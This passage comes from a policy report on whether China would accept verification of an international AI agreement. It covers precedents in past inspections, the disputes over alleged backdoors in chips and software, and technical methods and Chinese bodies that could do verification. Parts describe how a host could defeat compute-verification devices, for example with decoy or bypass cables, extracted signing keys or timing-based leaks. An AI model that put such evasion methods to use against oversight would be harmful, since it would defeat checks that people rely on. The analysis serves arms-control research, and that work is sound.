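In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began meeting their counterparts from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify a test ban, and how to guard and account for nuclear material. Each laboratory chose whom to send and the host decided what visitors could see, so these visits were not inspections. In July 1998, at a civilian institute near Beijing, they jointly demonstrated cameras, seals and other equipment for protecting nuclear material.

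This was almost exactly the kind of cooperation that AI verification would need at the start, with engineers from both sides handling the same equipment before their governments had to rely on it. It ended within a year. In May 1999, a US congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear weapons designs from the laboratories, which China denied, and American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. After these events, neither government could easily defend visits between nuclear weapons designers.

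American fears of espionage did at least as much damage here as Chinese secrecy. An exchange between OpenAI engineers and Chinese ones would face similar accusations in Congress the first time someone stole a model, even if the exchange had nothing to do with the theft. The two countries did eventually return to a narrower subject, nuclear security, and opened a training centre for it in Beijing in 2016, 17 years later.

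### Copenhagen and Wuhan

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the United States wanted outside checks on the emissions cuts that developing countries promised. China would accept them on foreign-funded projects, but not on those it funded itself. It argued that such checks would violate its sovereignty, and that rich countries had caused most of the problem. The compromise was "international consultations and analysis" of national reports, under guidelines that would respect sovereignty.

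Experts chosen by the UN climate secretariat read a government's report and ask questions about it, but they don't visit power stations. China submitted its first report for this process in 2017. Much of the earlier argument had been over whether to call the process verification, and Beijing conceded more on what the process involved than on its name. The review is weak, though, because the experts mostly depend on figures from the government they are reviewing. Satellites can now measure some emissions from power stations independently, but they would help much less in checking an AI training run.

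The inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 was harder for Beijing, because foreigners were looking into whether something had gone wrong in China. The World Health Organization (WHO) and China agreed on a joint study with 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts. WHO assembled the foreign team, which arrived in Wuhan in January 2021. The team spent two weeks in quarantine and about two weeks on visits, including a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Chinese officials gave the team summaries of the earliest known cases but not the full patient records it had asked for.

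The joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The day it came out, WHO's director-general said that the experts had had trouble getting raw data and that the possibility of an accident needed more investigation. That July, WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China refused, and a vice-minister of health said the plan showed arrogance towards science.

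China's conduct would look much the same whether it had something to hide or thought that no finding would satisfy its accusers. The case supports Schaefer's worry about how China would handle an AI accident, because outside experts got the least access to the records most likely to settle the matter.

### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out biological weapons, for which there are no inspections to compare.

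| Case | Who inspects | Who chooses the inspectors | Where | What they can see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | OPCW | OPCW, though China can reject individuals | Declared plants and abandoned-weapon sites | Equipment, records and some samples | 701 visits by the end of 2024 |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA | IAEA, with China's consent | Civilian facilities that China offers | Nuclear material and records | In force since 1989, at a few sites |
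| Nuclear test ban | CTBTO | CTBTO, from governments' nominees | Suspected test sites, once the treaty is in force | Signs of an explosion, but not unrelated secrets | No inspections, but six certified stations in China by August 2025 |
| US exports | US Commerce Department | The department | Chinese buyers' premises | Licensed goods and their use | Delays, then more visits after the 2022 penalty |
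| Audits | PCAOB | PCAOB | Hong Kong, and later Shanghai | Audit papers and staff, with some data only in camera | Full access since 2022, by the American account |
| Laboratory exchange | Nobody | Each laboratory sent its own scientists | Both countries | What the host chose to show | Collapsed in 1999 |
| Climate reports | Experts under the UN climate convention | The convention's secretariat | No visits | Government reports | China accepted review but not inspection |
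| COVID-19 origins | WHO and Chinese experts jointly | WHO chose the foreign half | Wuhan | Summaries, but not full patient records | China refused a second phase |

The clearest pattern is that China accepts routine inspections more readily than those that follow an accusation. It has let the OPCW into hundreds of chemical plants that nobody suspected of violations, but it fought to make test ban inspections rare and refused the laboratory audits in Wuhan. An AI agreement would therefore probably have a better chance if inspectors visited every large data centre on a schedule, or chose some at random, than if they came only after an American complaint. Random visits also protect the host's reputation because they don't imply guilt.

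China has usually kept some control over what foreigners see. It chooses which nuclear facilities are open to inspection, arranges the export visits and runs the monitoring stations. The audit inspections were an exception on the most important point, because the PCAOB chose its own targets, but it still received the papers through a Chinese regulator. A data centre operator could similarly hand over records through a Chinese ministry without undermining the inspection, provided the inspectors chose the records and could tell if any were missing.

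China's record with inspectors does not clearly show that it trusts treaty bodies more than it trusts Americans. China gave American auditors more access in 2022 than it gave WHO in 2021, and under its Additional Protocol, the IAEA cannot make the short-notice visits that other countries allow. The OPCW's record is very good, but its inspectors mostly visit ordinary factories, which may explain their welcome better than the fact that they work for a treaty body.

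Reciprocity also seems to matter less in practice than Chinese statements on AI suggest. The audit agreement was reciprocal mainly on paper, and the export visits weren't reciprocal at all. In both cases, Chinese companies stood to lose American investors or suppliers if Beijing refused. China might therefore accept one-sided checks on the location of imported chips as a condition of sale. These cases don't show that it would accept one-sided checks on how much training its developers do, including on chips made by Huawei.

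Those two cases give some support to McGuire's view that pressure works. After years of delay, Beijing acted when Washington set a deadline and a penalty. But the penalty was specific, and China could avoid it by doing one thing. Congress asked for access to the auditors first, with removal of the Chinese companies from American exchanges as the penalty for refusal. For chip controls, McGuire proposes roughly the reverse order, with the penalty first and the request afterward.

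### How an AI inspection would differ

AI inspectors may have to stay on site, whereas a chemical inspector leaves after a day and an auditor reads papers about last year's accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. It would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. China has accepted nothing like this in any other field. A limit that covered only the largest training runs would need far fewer inspectors, but they would work in the most sensitive buildings.

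The draft also relies on kinds of evidence that China rejected in the test ban talks. Scher and colleagues would combine intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find hidden chips. Sha's objection to "human intelligence" would cover most informants, and Beijing would be at least as hostile to Chinese engineers who reported their employers to a foreign body. Beijing might accept power records, customs data or satellite images more easily, especially if both governments could examine the originals.

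The compromise over votes wouldn't work under the draft either, because the United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council. Depending on the voting rule, either government could order an inspection alone or block one alone. The negotiators could avoid this problem by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year that needed no vote. With six each, a government would have a good reason not to waste them on frivolous accusations, and the other would know the most inspections it would have to accept.

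The time needed to set up inspections is another difficulty. China took four years to turn its 1985 nuclear offer into an agreement in force, and 20 years to get its first test ban station certified. A treaty on nuclear explosions can still work after such delays because the physics doesn't change. An AI inspection system that took even four years to set up would probably be designed to detect outdated kinds of chips or training.

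Eight cases are also too few to support a firm prediction, and they are not independent. The audit agreement and the rise in export visits both came in the second half of 2022, when Beijing may have wanted calmer relations with Washington for reasons unrelated to inspections. Several of the other cases date from the 1990s, when China was much weaker and more eager to join international institutions. If China were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention for the first time in 2026, it might not agree to visits that its chemical companies now treat as routine.

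## Whether China could trust a verification device made abroad

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets someone get into a product, or get information out of it, without the owner's knowledge. Chinese engineers would have even more reason to look for one in a foreign verification device, since the device's purpose would be to give foreigners information about the building it was in.

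### What China alleged about the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator also noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. It asked Nvidia for documents, but its statement didn't describe any test of an H20 or any case of a chip sending information abroad.

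Nvidia published its denial within a week, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may have had a commercial motive for discouraging the H20. But officials discouraged the chip most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A backdoor would do the most damage there, so the fear of one was probably at least partly real.

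### American plans to locate exported chips

The American proposals that the regulator mentioned were also real. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. It isn't law yet. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

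The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose on-site audits, sworn statements from companies, or a signal from the chip itself. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the mechanism would only locate chips and couldn't disable them.

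A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a server whose location is known. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main weakness as the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracts the key can have another computer answer in the chip's place.

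In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

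Nvidia had already developed an optional location feature based on signal delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, it said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits. A Chinese official could fairly say that Nvidia had called tracking a gift to hackers and then required it of many customers 15 months later, although software that a customer knowingly installs is not a hidden backdoor.

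Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. Each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, so Washington could presumably stop a chip from working by refusing to renew the licence. American law would then require something close to the remote shutdown capability that the Chinese regulator alleged, without offering evidence, in the H20.

A case from October 2026 shows how information can leak without a deliberate backdoor. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell these chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava found them through a monitoring tool that Nvidia makes for data-centre operators. Outsiders can often reach the tool over the internet, sometimes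 without a password. Lava couldn't tell where the chips physically were. Someone had probably set up the tool badly, but a verification device would also collect data about chips, and a careless operator could expose it in the same way.

### Hidden code in Claude Code

Anthropic gave Beijing much stronger grounds for suspicion in 2026. In March the company began secretly checking whether users of Claude Code, its software for writing and correcting computer programs, were in China or worked for Chinese AI laboratories. The hidden code reportedly looked for signs such as Chinese time-zone settings and sent what it found to Anthropic in concealed messages, according to Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

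Security researchers found the code about three months later. An Anthropic engineer then said it was an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation and that the company was removing it, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

Shen (2026) reported in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* that the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its employees from using Anthropic's Claude Code at work from 10 July. On 8 July, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned that the software could send users' locations and identifying information abroad without their consent. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the product, according to Chow (2026) in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*.

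Anthropic admitted hiding tracking code in its product, so the central fact is undisputed, unlike in the H20 case. The published reports don't describe the code copying anyone's files or programs. Alibaba also had its own reasons to be hostile, since Anthropic had accused it of distillation and Alibaba was recommending its own coding tool to employees.

The official warning was milder than Alibaba's ban, telling users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the tracking code. This is some evidence that Chinese technical officials will accept a foreign product once its maker has removed a fault they can identify. This fault was fairly easy to check for because the software ran on users' own computers, where researchers could study it. A function built into an advanced chip would be much harder to detect.

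### Chinese rules on cryptography

A verification device would use cryptography to sign its reports, so that nobody could alter them undetected on the way to the inspector. China regulates such products under its Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020. Commercial cryptography products that affect national security or the public interest must pass testing and certification by a qualified institution before anyone can sell them. The government can also require an import licence for some encryption products. The law forbids officials from demanding a company's source code.

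Beijing could exempt a verification device, but it would more likely want a Chinese laboratory to certify it. That would fit an agreement under which each government appointed its own validator. The two governments could find it harder to agree on cryptography. China has its own national standards for encryption and digital signatures, and each government may suspect that the other knows a weakness in the methods it promotes. The device could sign every report twice, once with a Chinese method and once with an American one, so that a forger would have to break both.

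### Leaks and false reports

The host country fears that a verification device will leak secrets, and the other government fears that it will give false reports. Guarding against one risk makes it harder to guard against the other. A sealed device is harder for the host to tamper with, but the host can't look inside to see whether it is leaking. If the host can open the device whenever it likes, the other government has less reason to believe the reports.

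The host can reduce leaks by controlling what leaves the building. If the device may send only one "yes" or "no" a day, it sends one bit of information a day. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 22 billion years to send at that rate. The device might have a hidden radio or send extra information by varying when it answers, but the host can put it in a shielded room and release every answer at noon.

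Even a single bit can be damaging if it reveals, for example, whether the building contains a military model. Delaying verification may help protect some of these secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that governments may need to agree on how long to wait between an activity and its verification. An inspector who learns in June what a data centre was doing in January has less to offer an intelligence service, but will also discover any violation five months late.

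The host could defeat the device without breaking into it by connecting it to a decoy cable that carries innocent traffic. The device would report that traffic accurately but miss the real work happening elsewhere. Even the best device therefore needs inspectors or cameras to confirm what it is connected to.

### Counting chips and limiting their connections

The simplest approach requires almost no new technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Inspectors would learn the location, type, number and layout of the declared chips, but almost nothing about what the chips were computing. Chinese engineers could take a sample camera apart. Chemical weapons inspectors already use recording equipment in China.

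Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers don't need new hardware either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes both as relatively simple, but with success that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Beijing might object to these methods more than to a machine, since it rejected evidence from spies and informants in the test ban talks.

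Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything outside. Sending text takes little capacity. A group that produced 100,000 short pieces of text a second, at about four bytes each, would send 0.4 megabytes a second. Training one large model across many groups takes far more. If each update to a trillion weights took up 2 terabytes, sending one update over a link of 10 megabytes a second would take more than two days, and a large training run involves many thousands of updates.

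This method might suit Chinese concerns well, because the limiting device doesn't need to send reports to anyone and inspectors don't need to see the host's code. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing equipment. But the host could run another cable around the limiter, so inspectors would still have to watch the room. Developers are also learning to train models over slower connections. If they compressed each update a hundredfold, the same link could send it in about 33 minutes. The limit also wouldn't stop each group of 128 chips from training a smaller model on its own.

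### Recording traffic with network taps

A network tap copies the data that pass along a cable between chips. For verification, the tap would turn the data into a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The inspector would receive the fingerprint, while the data stayed with the host. Later the inspector could pick a moment and ask the host to show the data from that moment to a trusted computer, which would compute the fingerprint again. If the host had changed even one digit, the two fingerprints wouldn't match.

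Taps can therefore show that the host hasn't rewritten its records, but not yet that a group of chips ran only the job the host declared. Baker and colleagues list that as an open research problem. The strongest versions would also need redesigned hardware near the chips. The inspector would see only fingerprints, but the tap would handle some of the most sensitive data in the building, so a backdoor in it would be especially harmful.

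Harack and colleagues think engineers could build devices that sit outside the AI chip in as little as several months. For network devices at scale, they say the difficulty, cost and time required are still unknown. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Even a successful pilot would leave much unproven about verifying the rules that concern Baker and colleagues, which cover thousands of chips running for months.

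### Recomputing a sample

An honest rerun of a job from a data centre's log may produce slightly different numbers, because chips can add the same figures in a different order and round them differently. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a cheating host may try to hide something within them. A host could also write code or data designed to pass the check, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for this.

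The inspector also has to account for chip time that isn't in the log. For example, suppose a country has 200,000 declared chips, each of which can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed in training. Training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations would take about 350 million chip-hours. Over 90 days the chips have 432 million hours available, so a violation would use about 80% of them. The inspector could rule it out by confirming that a little over 20% of the hours went to something else. Over a year the chips have 1.75 billion hours available, so a violation would need only 20% of them, and the inspector would have to account for more than 80%. Power meters could help by showing whether the chips did more work than the log records.

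Recomputation, which means rerunning a job to check that the results match, gives the strongest evidence about individual jobs, but the computer doing the rerun needs access to the code, the data and often the weights. If that computer is secure, the other government learns only whether the results matched, but a security flaw could leak the host's best model. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers of this kind "a tall order".

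### A data centre that both sides verify

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The checks would work as follows:

1. Hardware in the host's own data centre makes a fingerprint of the code, data and model used in a job.
2. The host sends the originals to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprint.
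4. The computers run the other government's tests, which can stay secret from the host.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

This could prove much more than a count of chips could, for example that a company had tested the same model it was running for customers. In theory neither government would learn the other's secrets, but both would send valuable models and secret tests to one building, which would make it a prime target for spies. Its location would matter too, because a government that left the agreement might seize a building on its territory. The two sides could reduce the damage by sending only small samples and erasing them after each test.

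The fingerprints in the first step could come from a network device or from "confidential computing", a chip feature that uses encryption to hide data from the chip's operator and can prove which program ran. Leading chips already have this feature, so it would be quicker to introduce. But Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's design and keys, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's on Chinese chips. After the H20 dispute, a separate network device looks easier for China to accept. Scher and Thiergart also warn that today's chips may not be secure enough against a well-equipped government.

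### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can prove | What the other side should learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | The declared chips are still there | Number, type and layout of the chips | Could start once inspectors have access |
| Limits on connections | Separate groups of chips can't easily train one model together | Very little | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
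| Network taps | The host hasn't rewritten its records of traffic | Fingerprints of the data | Pilot on one rack |
| Recomputing a sample | The sampled log entries are accurate | Whether the results match | Pilot on one rack, with no trusted computer for large-scale use |
| Jointly verified data centre | The model or job follows an agreed rule | The result of a test | Probably several years away |

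Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they describe need years of research. Baker and colleagues list problems that engineers have yet to solve, and think governments could probably get around the technical methods until then.

These reports broadly agree, but they share some authors. Aaron Scher helped write the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues. None of the three lists a Chinese institution among its authors' affiliations, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether Chinese engineers would trust the designs.

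Evidence from attempts to defeat the devices would be more useful. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running such tests on Nvidia H100 servers. Amodo says that a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. If Chinese engineers could attack the same equipment and publish their findings, Beijing would have more reason to believe them than to believe a foreign laboratory's report.

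### Devices that can stop a chip

Some designs would prevent violations as well as detect them. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and block forbidden computations. If someone tampered with the processor, it would disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

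An automatic limit would be valuable if a violation could do serious harm before inspectors noticed it. But to Beijing it would be much like the remote shutdown that the regulator alleged in 2025, and a fault or cyberattack could stop Chinese data centres during a crisis. To address this, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose that the processor check the rules locally, without contacting anyone abroad, and that several authorised parties approve any change to the rules. With only two parties, each would have a veto, so China could block a new American restriction but also a repair that Washington considered urgent. Devices that only report would probably be easier for China to accept, at least at first.

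### Ways to share trust

Dong Ting asks for joint design, the most obvious way to make a device less foreign. If Chinese and American engineers agree on every component, neither government can easily put a backdoor in the plans. A factory could still add one, so Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides take part in manufacturing, using older and simpler chip factories. A network device doesn't need the most advanced chips, and the larger parts on older chips should be easier to examine.

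Open designs let many more people look for faults, including experts independent of both governments. They also let each side build its own copy. But publishing a design doesn't prove that an installed device follows it. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a reliable way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design.

Alternatively, the two governments could each supply a device and connect both to the same cable. This would make false reports much harder but leaks somewhat easier. Suppose each device has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, and the flaws are independent. The chance that both are flawed, so that neither gives a reliable report, is only 0.25%. The chance that at least one is flawed, and might leak, is almost 10%. The host can limit the second risk by passing the foreign device's reports through its own equipment, which could block a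 report but not forge one. The governments would also have to decide what to do if the devices disagreed. Recomputing the disputed job would be better than each side relying on its own device.

Random dismantling is useful because engineers can't fully check the most advanced chips without destroying them, according to Harack and colleagues. Suppose an American supplier delivers 200 supposedly identical devices, and has altered 10 of them. Chinese engineers choose 30 at random and take them apart. The chance that all 30 are clean is:

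(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19

They will therefore find at least one altered device about 81% of the time, or about 97% of the time if they dismantle 60. A supplier who altered many devices would run a large risk of being caught.

This assumes that the engineers recognise an alteration when they see it. If they notice only half of the altered devices they take apart, dismantling 30 finds a problem about 55% of the time. If only one device has been altered, dismantling 30 would catch it only 15% of the time. China could reduce that danger by assigning the remaining devices to sites at random, so that the supplier couldn't choose to send the altered one to the most important data centre.

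The Americans could use the same method to look for Chinese tampering. If 170 devices went into service and the host later altered 10, American engineers who recalled 30 at random would pick at least one altered device about 86% of the time. Both governments would need a random draw that neither could control, and the supplier would have to make enough spares to replace the devices the governments destroyed.

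These methods work better together. With an open design, engineers know what they should find when they dismantle a device, and joint manufacturing gives a dishonest supplier fewer chances to alter one. None of these methods protects against a mistake that both sides have missed.

### Could the two countries do the research together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research and concludes that verification and shared protocols (agreed procedures) may be particularly suitable for rivals to work on together. Other areas look riskier because testing models for dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge involves national security information, and some methods for making models safer also make them more capable.

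There is a Cold War precedent for cooperating on simple devices. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, which China never joined, members could fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or require the visitors to use one of its own. An AI agreement could give China similar rights to examine an American device before installation or supply an equivalent that American engineers had tested.

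The case against is that, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, any such cooperation carries risks. A rival might catch up faster, learn secrets or plant a backdoor in something the two sides built together, and the research might make AI more capable everywhere. The last risk seems small for a network tap, but the others are more serious. Americans might worry that work on secure chips would help Huawei, while Chinese engineers who pointed out a weakness in a device might reveal how their own intelligence services attack similar equipment. Bucknall and colleagues didn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so they can't show that it would be worth these risks.

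Engineers could avoid some of the danger by starting with equipment and models that neither side minds exposing. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, before their governments relied on the methods in a treaty. For AI, each country could set up a small rack of older chips, run a published model on it and let the other connect its verification device. The hosts would try to hide a training run, and the visitors would try to get a secret planted for the test out of the building.

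## Which bodies China might accept to build, test or run verification

China has several institutions that test AI models, an association that represents them abroad, and a nuclear weapons laboratory that once studied verification with Americans. No Chinese official is known to have named any of them, or any foreign body, as an acceptable verifier, so outsiders have to infer from indirect evidence which ones China might accept.

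The best hint about which bodies China might accept comes from CnAISDA, which launched at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and handed out proposals for international cooperation. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints them in English and Chinese. The English version includes "expert panels for global AI risk identification and assessment". The Chinese version goes slightly further, with a global group of experts who would identify risks and test for them.

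CnAISDA also proposed that leading AI countries build testing and "validation" platforms with developing ones. Its word for validation, *yanzheng*, is the one engineers use for checking that something works, whereas Chinese diplomats normally call arms control inspections *hecha*. CnAISDA therefore seems to have had in mind an international group of scientists testing AI systems, with governments holding their discussions at the United Nations. It did not propose that anyone inspect a country's data centres.

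Official texts are vaguer. China's *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a submission to the UN on military AI, supports multilateralism, and many different verifiers could satisfy that.

### What Beijing would look for

Five things seem likely to affect whether China would accept a body. Beijing would want a share in controlling the body and would not want Washington to have leverage over it. The body would need engineers who could do the work. A Chinese body would also need the authority to commit the state, or at least to make a data centre's owner cooperate. Officials would find a body easier to approve if China had already worked with it or with a similar one.

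How much each of these matters depends on the role. A university with no authority can design a good device. An operator can be less inventive than a designer but must be much more independent.

### CnAISDA and its members

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University, and its website was only in English. Britain's equivalent started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

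Unless it has grown a lot since then, CnAISDA can't build, test or run anything itself. It could still choose the Chinese engineers for a joint team. It already brings together most of the obvious institutions, so using it would spare the government from choosing one over the others.

CnAISDA's authority is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support, but it isn't clear which part of the government that support came from. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. American negotiators would want to know, since a ministry that hadn't backed CnAISDA might ignore what CnAISDA agreed to.

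Tsinghua is the most likely Chinese partner for designing a verification device. Andrew Yao and several of the scholars who write about cooperation with Washington work there, and it has long had close ties with foreign universities. The heads of Chinese universities are generally Party officials, which would reassure Beijing but worry Washington.

The Beijing Academy of AI's work with Singapore on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) is a useful precedent. But the US government put the academy on the Entity List in 2025, so an American supplier would need a license to send it controlled goods. Those might include parts for a device the two sides were designing together.

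CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also tests models and is well placed to deal with companies. An industry alliance guided by the ministry published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more work on extreme risks. It published a framework for managing them in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together.

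Most of this experience is with models, though. Checking whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent takes different skills from checking whether a network tap contains a hidden radio. For hardware, Beijing might turn to another CnAISDA member, the China Center for Information Industry Development. Its membership surprised Singer and colleagues because it had done little on AI. But it coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the Chinese semiconductor industry association, and describes part of its work as testing for the military industry. Those contacts would help with chips but would also alarm the Pentagon.

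According to Asia Society, Concordia AI is the most active link between Chinese and American AI safety researchers in unofficial talks. It could help assemble a team and explain each side's worries to the other. But it has no formal negotiating authority, and neither government is likely to let it certify a device.

Asia Society also suggests watching Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on the UN's advisory body on AI. His institute appears to evaluate Chinese models. If he joined the Chinese delegation, that would be a sign Beijing wanted technical discussions as well as diplomatic ones.

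### Who could commit the Chinese state?

Asia Society found that no Chinese agency has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced AI. The internet regulator clears generative AI services before they launch, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the ministries of public security and state security deal with cyber threats. The military has its own channel. The institutes with the best technical knowledge have little power over any of these bodies.

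Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Xiao has used the same phrase about both countries, though she may have taken it from the earlier paper.

The commerce and foreign ministries, which talk to Washington, can't give orders to China's security, military and industrial agencies. If the trade teams agreed to let inspectors into data centres, someone more senior would have to make those agencies cooperate. Asia Society's paper mentions Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as a possible key figure, partly because he sits on the commission that oversees the internet regulator.

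China's lack of an agency to handle inspections may be easier to fix than it looks, since the Party can empower one by decree. Asia Society thinks the talks may push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of CnAISDA's members, though it also hopes for this outcome, so its forecast should be discounted a little. In the audit dispute, once Beijing had agreed to a deal, China's securities regulator handed over papers it had withheld for years. The lack of an agency could delay inspections, but it is poor evidence that China would refuse them.

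If Beijing needed a validator quickly, it might choose CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. In September 2025, CNCERT/CC and the cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers loss of control. Asia Society considers the framework the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. CNCERT/CC also works with the internet regulator, which summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. If the two bodies approved an American device, few people in China could call the approval naive.

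Another state centre, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, has examined American software. In 2003, Microsoft agreed to let it look at the source code of Windows. But the centre belongs to the Ministry of State Security. In 2017 the American security firm Recorded Future found that the centre's public database was slow to list some serious software flaws, apparently because the ministry was considering how to use them. Washington might tolerate the centre as China's validator if both sides had to tell each other about any flaw they found.

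The China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's nuclear weapons laboratory, has experience that the AI institutes lack, because its scientists worked with American scientists on verification until 1999. Most of those scientists have probably retired. The academy has also been on the Entity List since 1997, so a role for it is speculative.

American weapons laboratories have worked more directly on AI. Camp and Bachman wrote their paper on AI cooperation with China at Sandia, which a subsidiary of Honeywell runs for the National Nuclear Security Administration. Since April 2024, the agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. If the Chinese academy tried to defeat the security of an American verification device while Sandia did the same to a Chinese one, each government would have reason to believe its own laboratory's results. Neither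 laboratory should run the devices afterwards, since its staff would have obvious military uses for anything they saw.

### The United Nations, standards bodies and WAICO

Chinese officials call the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, and scholars have adopted the phrase, including Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) in the title of a paper. China's permanent seat and veto on the Security Council would give it a comfortable share of control. But the UN's AI bodies exist to hold discussions and review research, and they have no team that could take apart a network device. The UN might receive inspectors' reports or help choose the head of an inspection agency, though the United States might not accept even that limited role.

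Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could publish a common specification, for example of how a device should compute its fingerprints. Chinese and American laboratories could then test devices against it. China might resist, because it has opposed setting verification rules for nuclear disarmament before there is a treaty.

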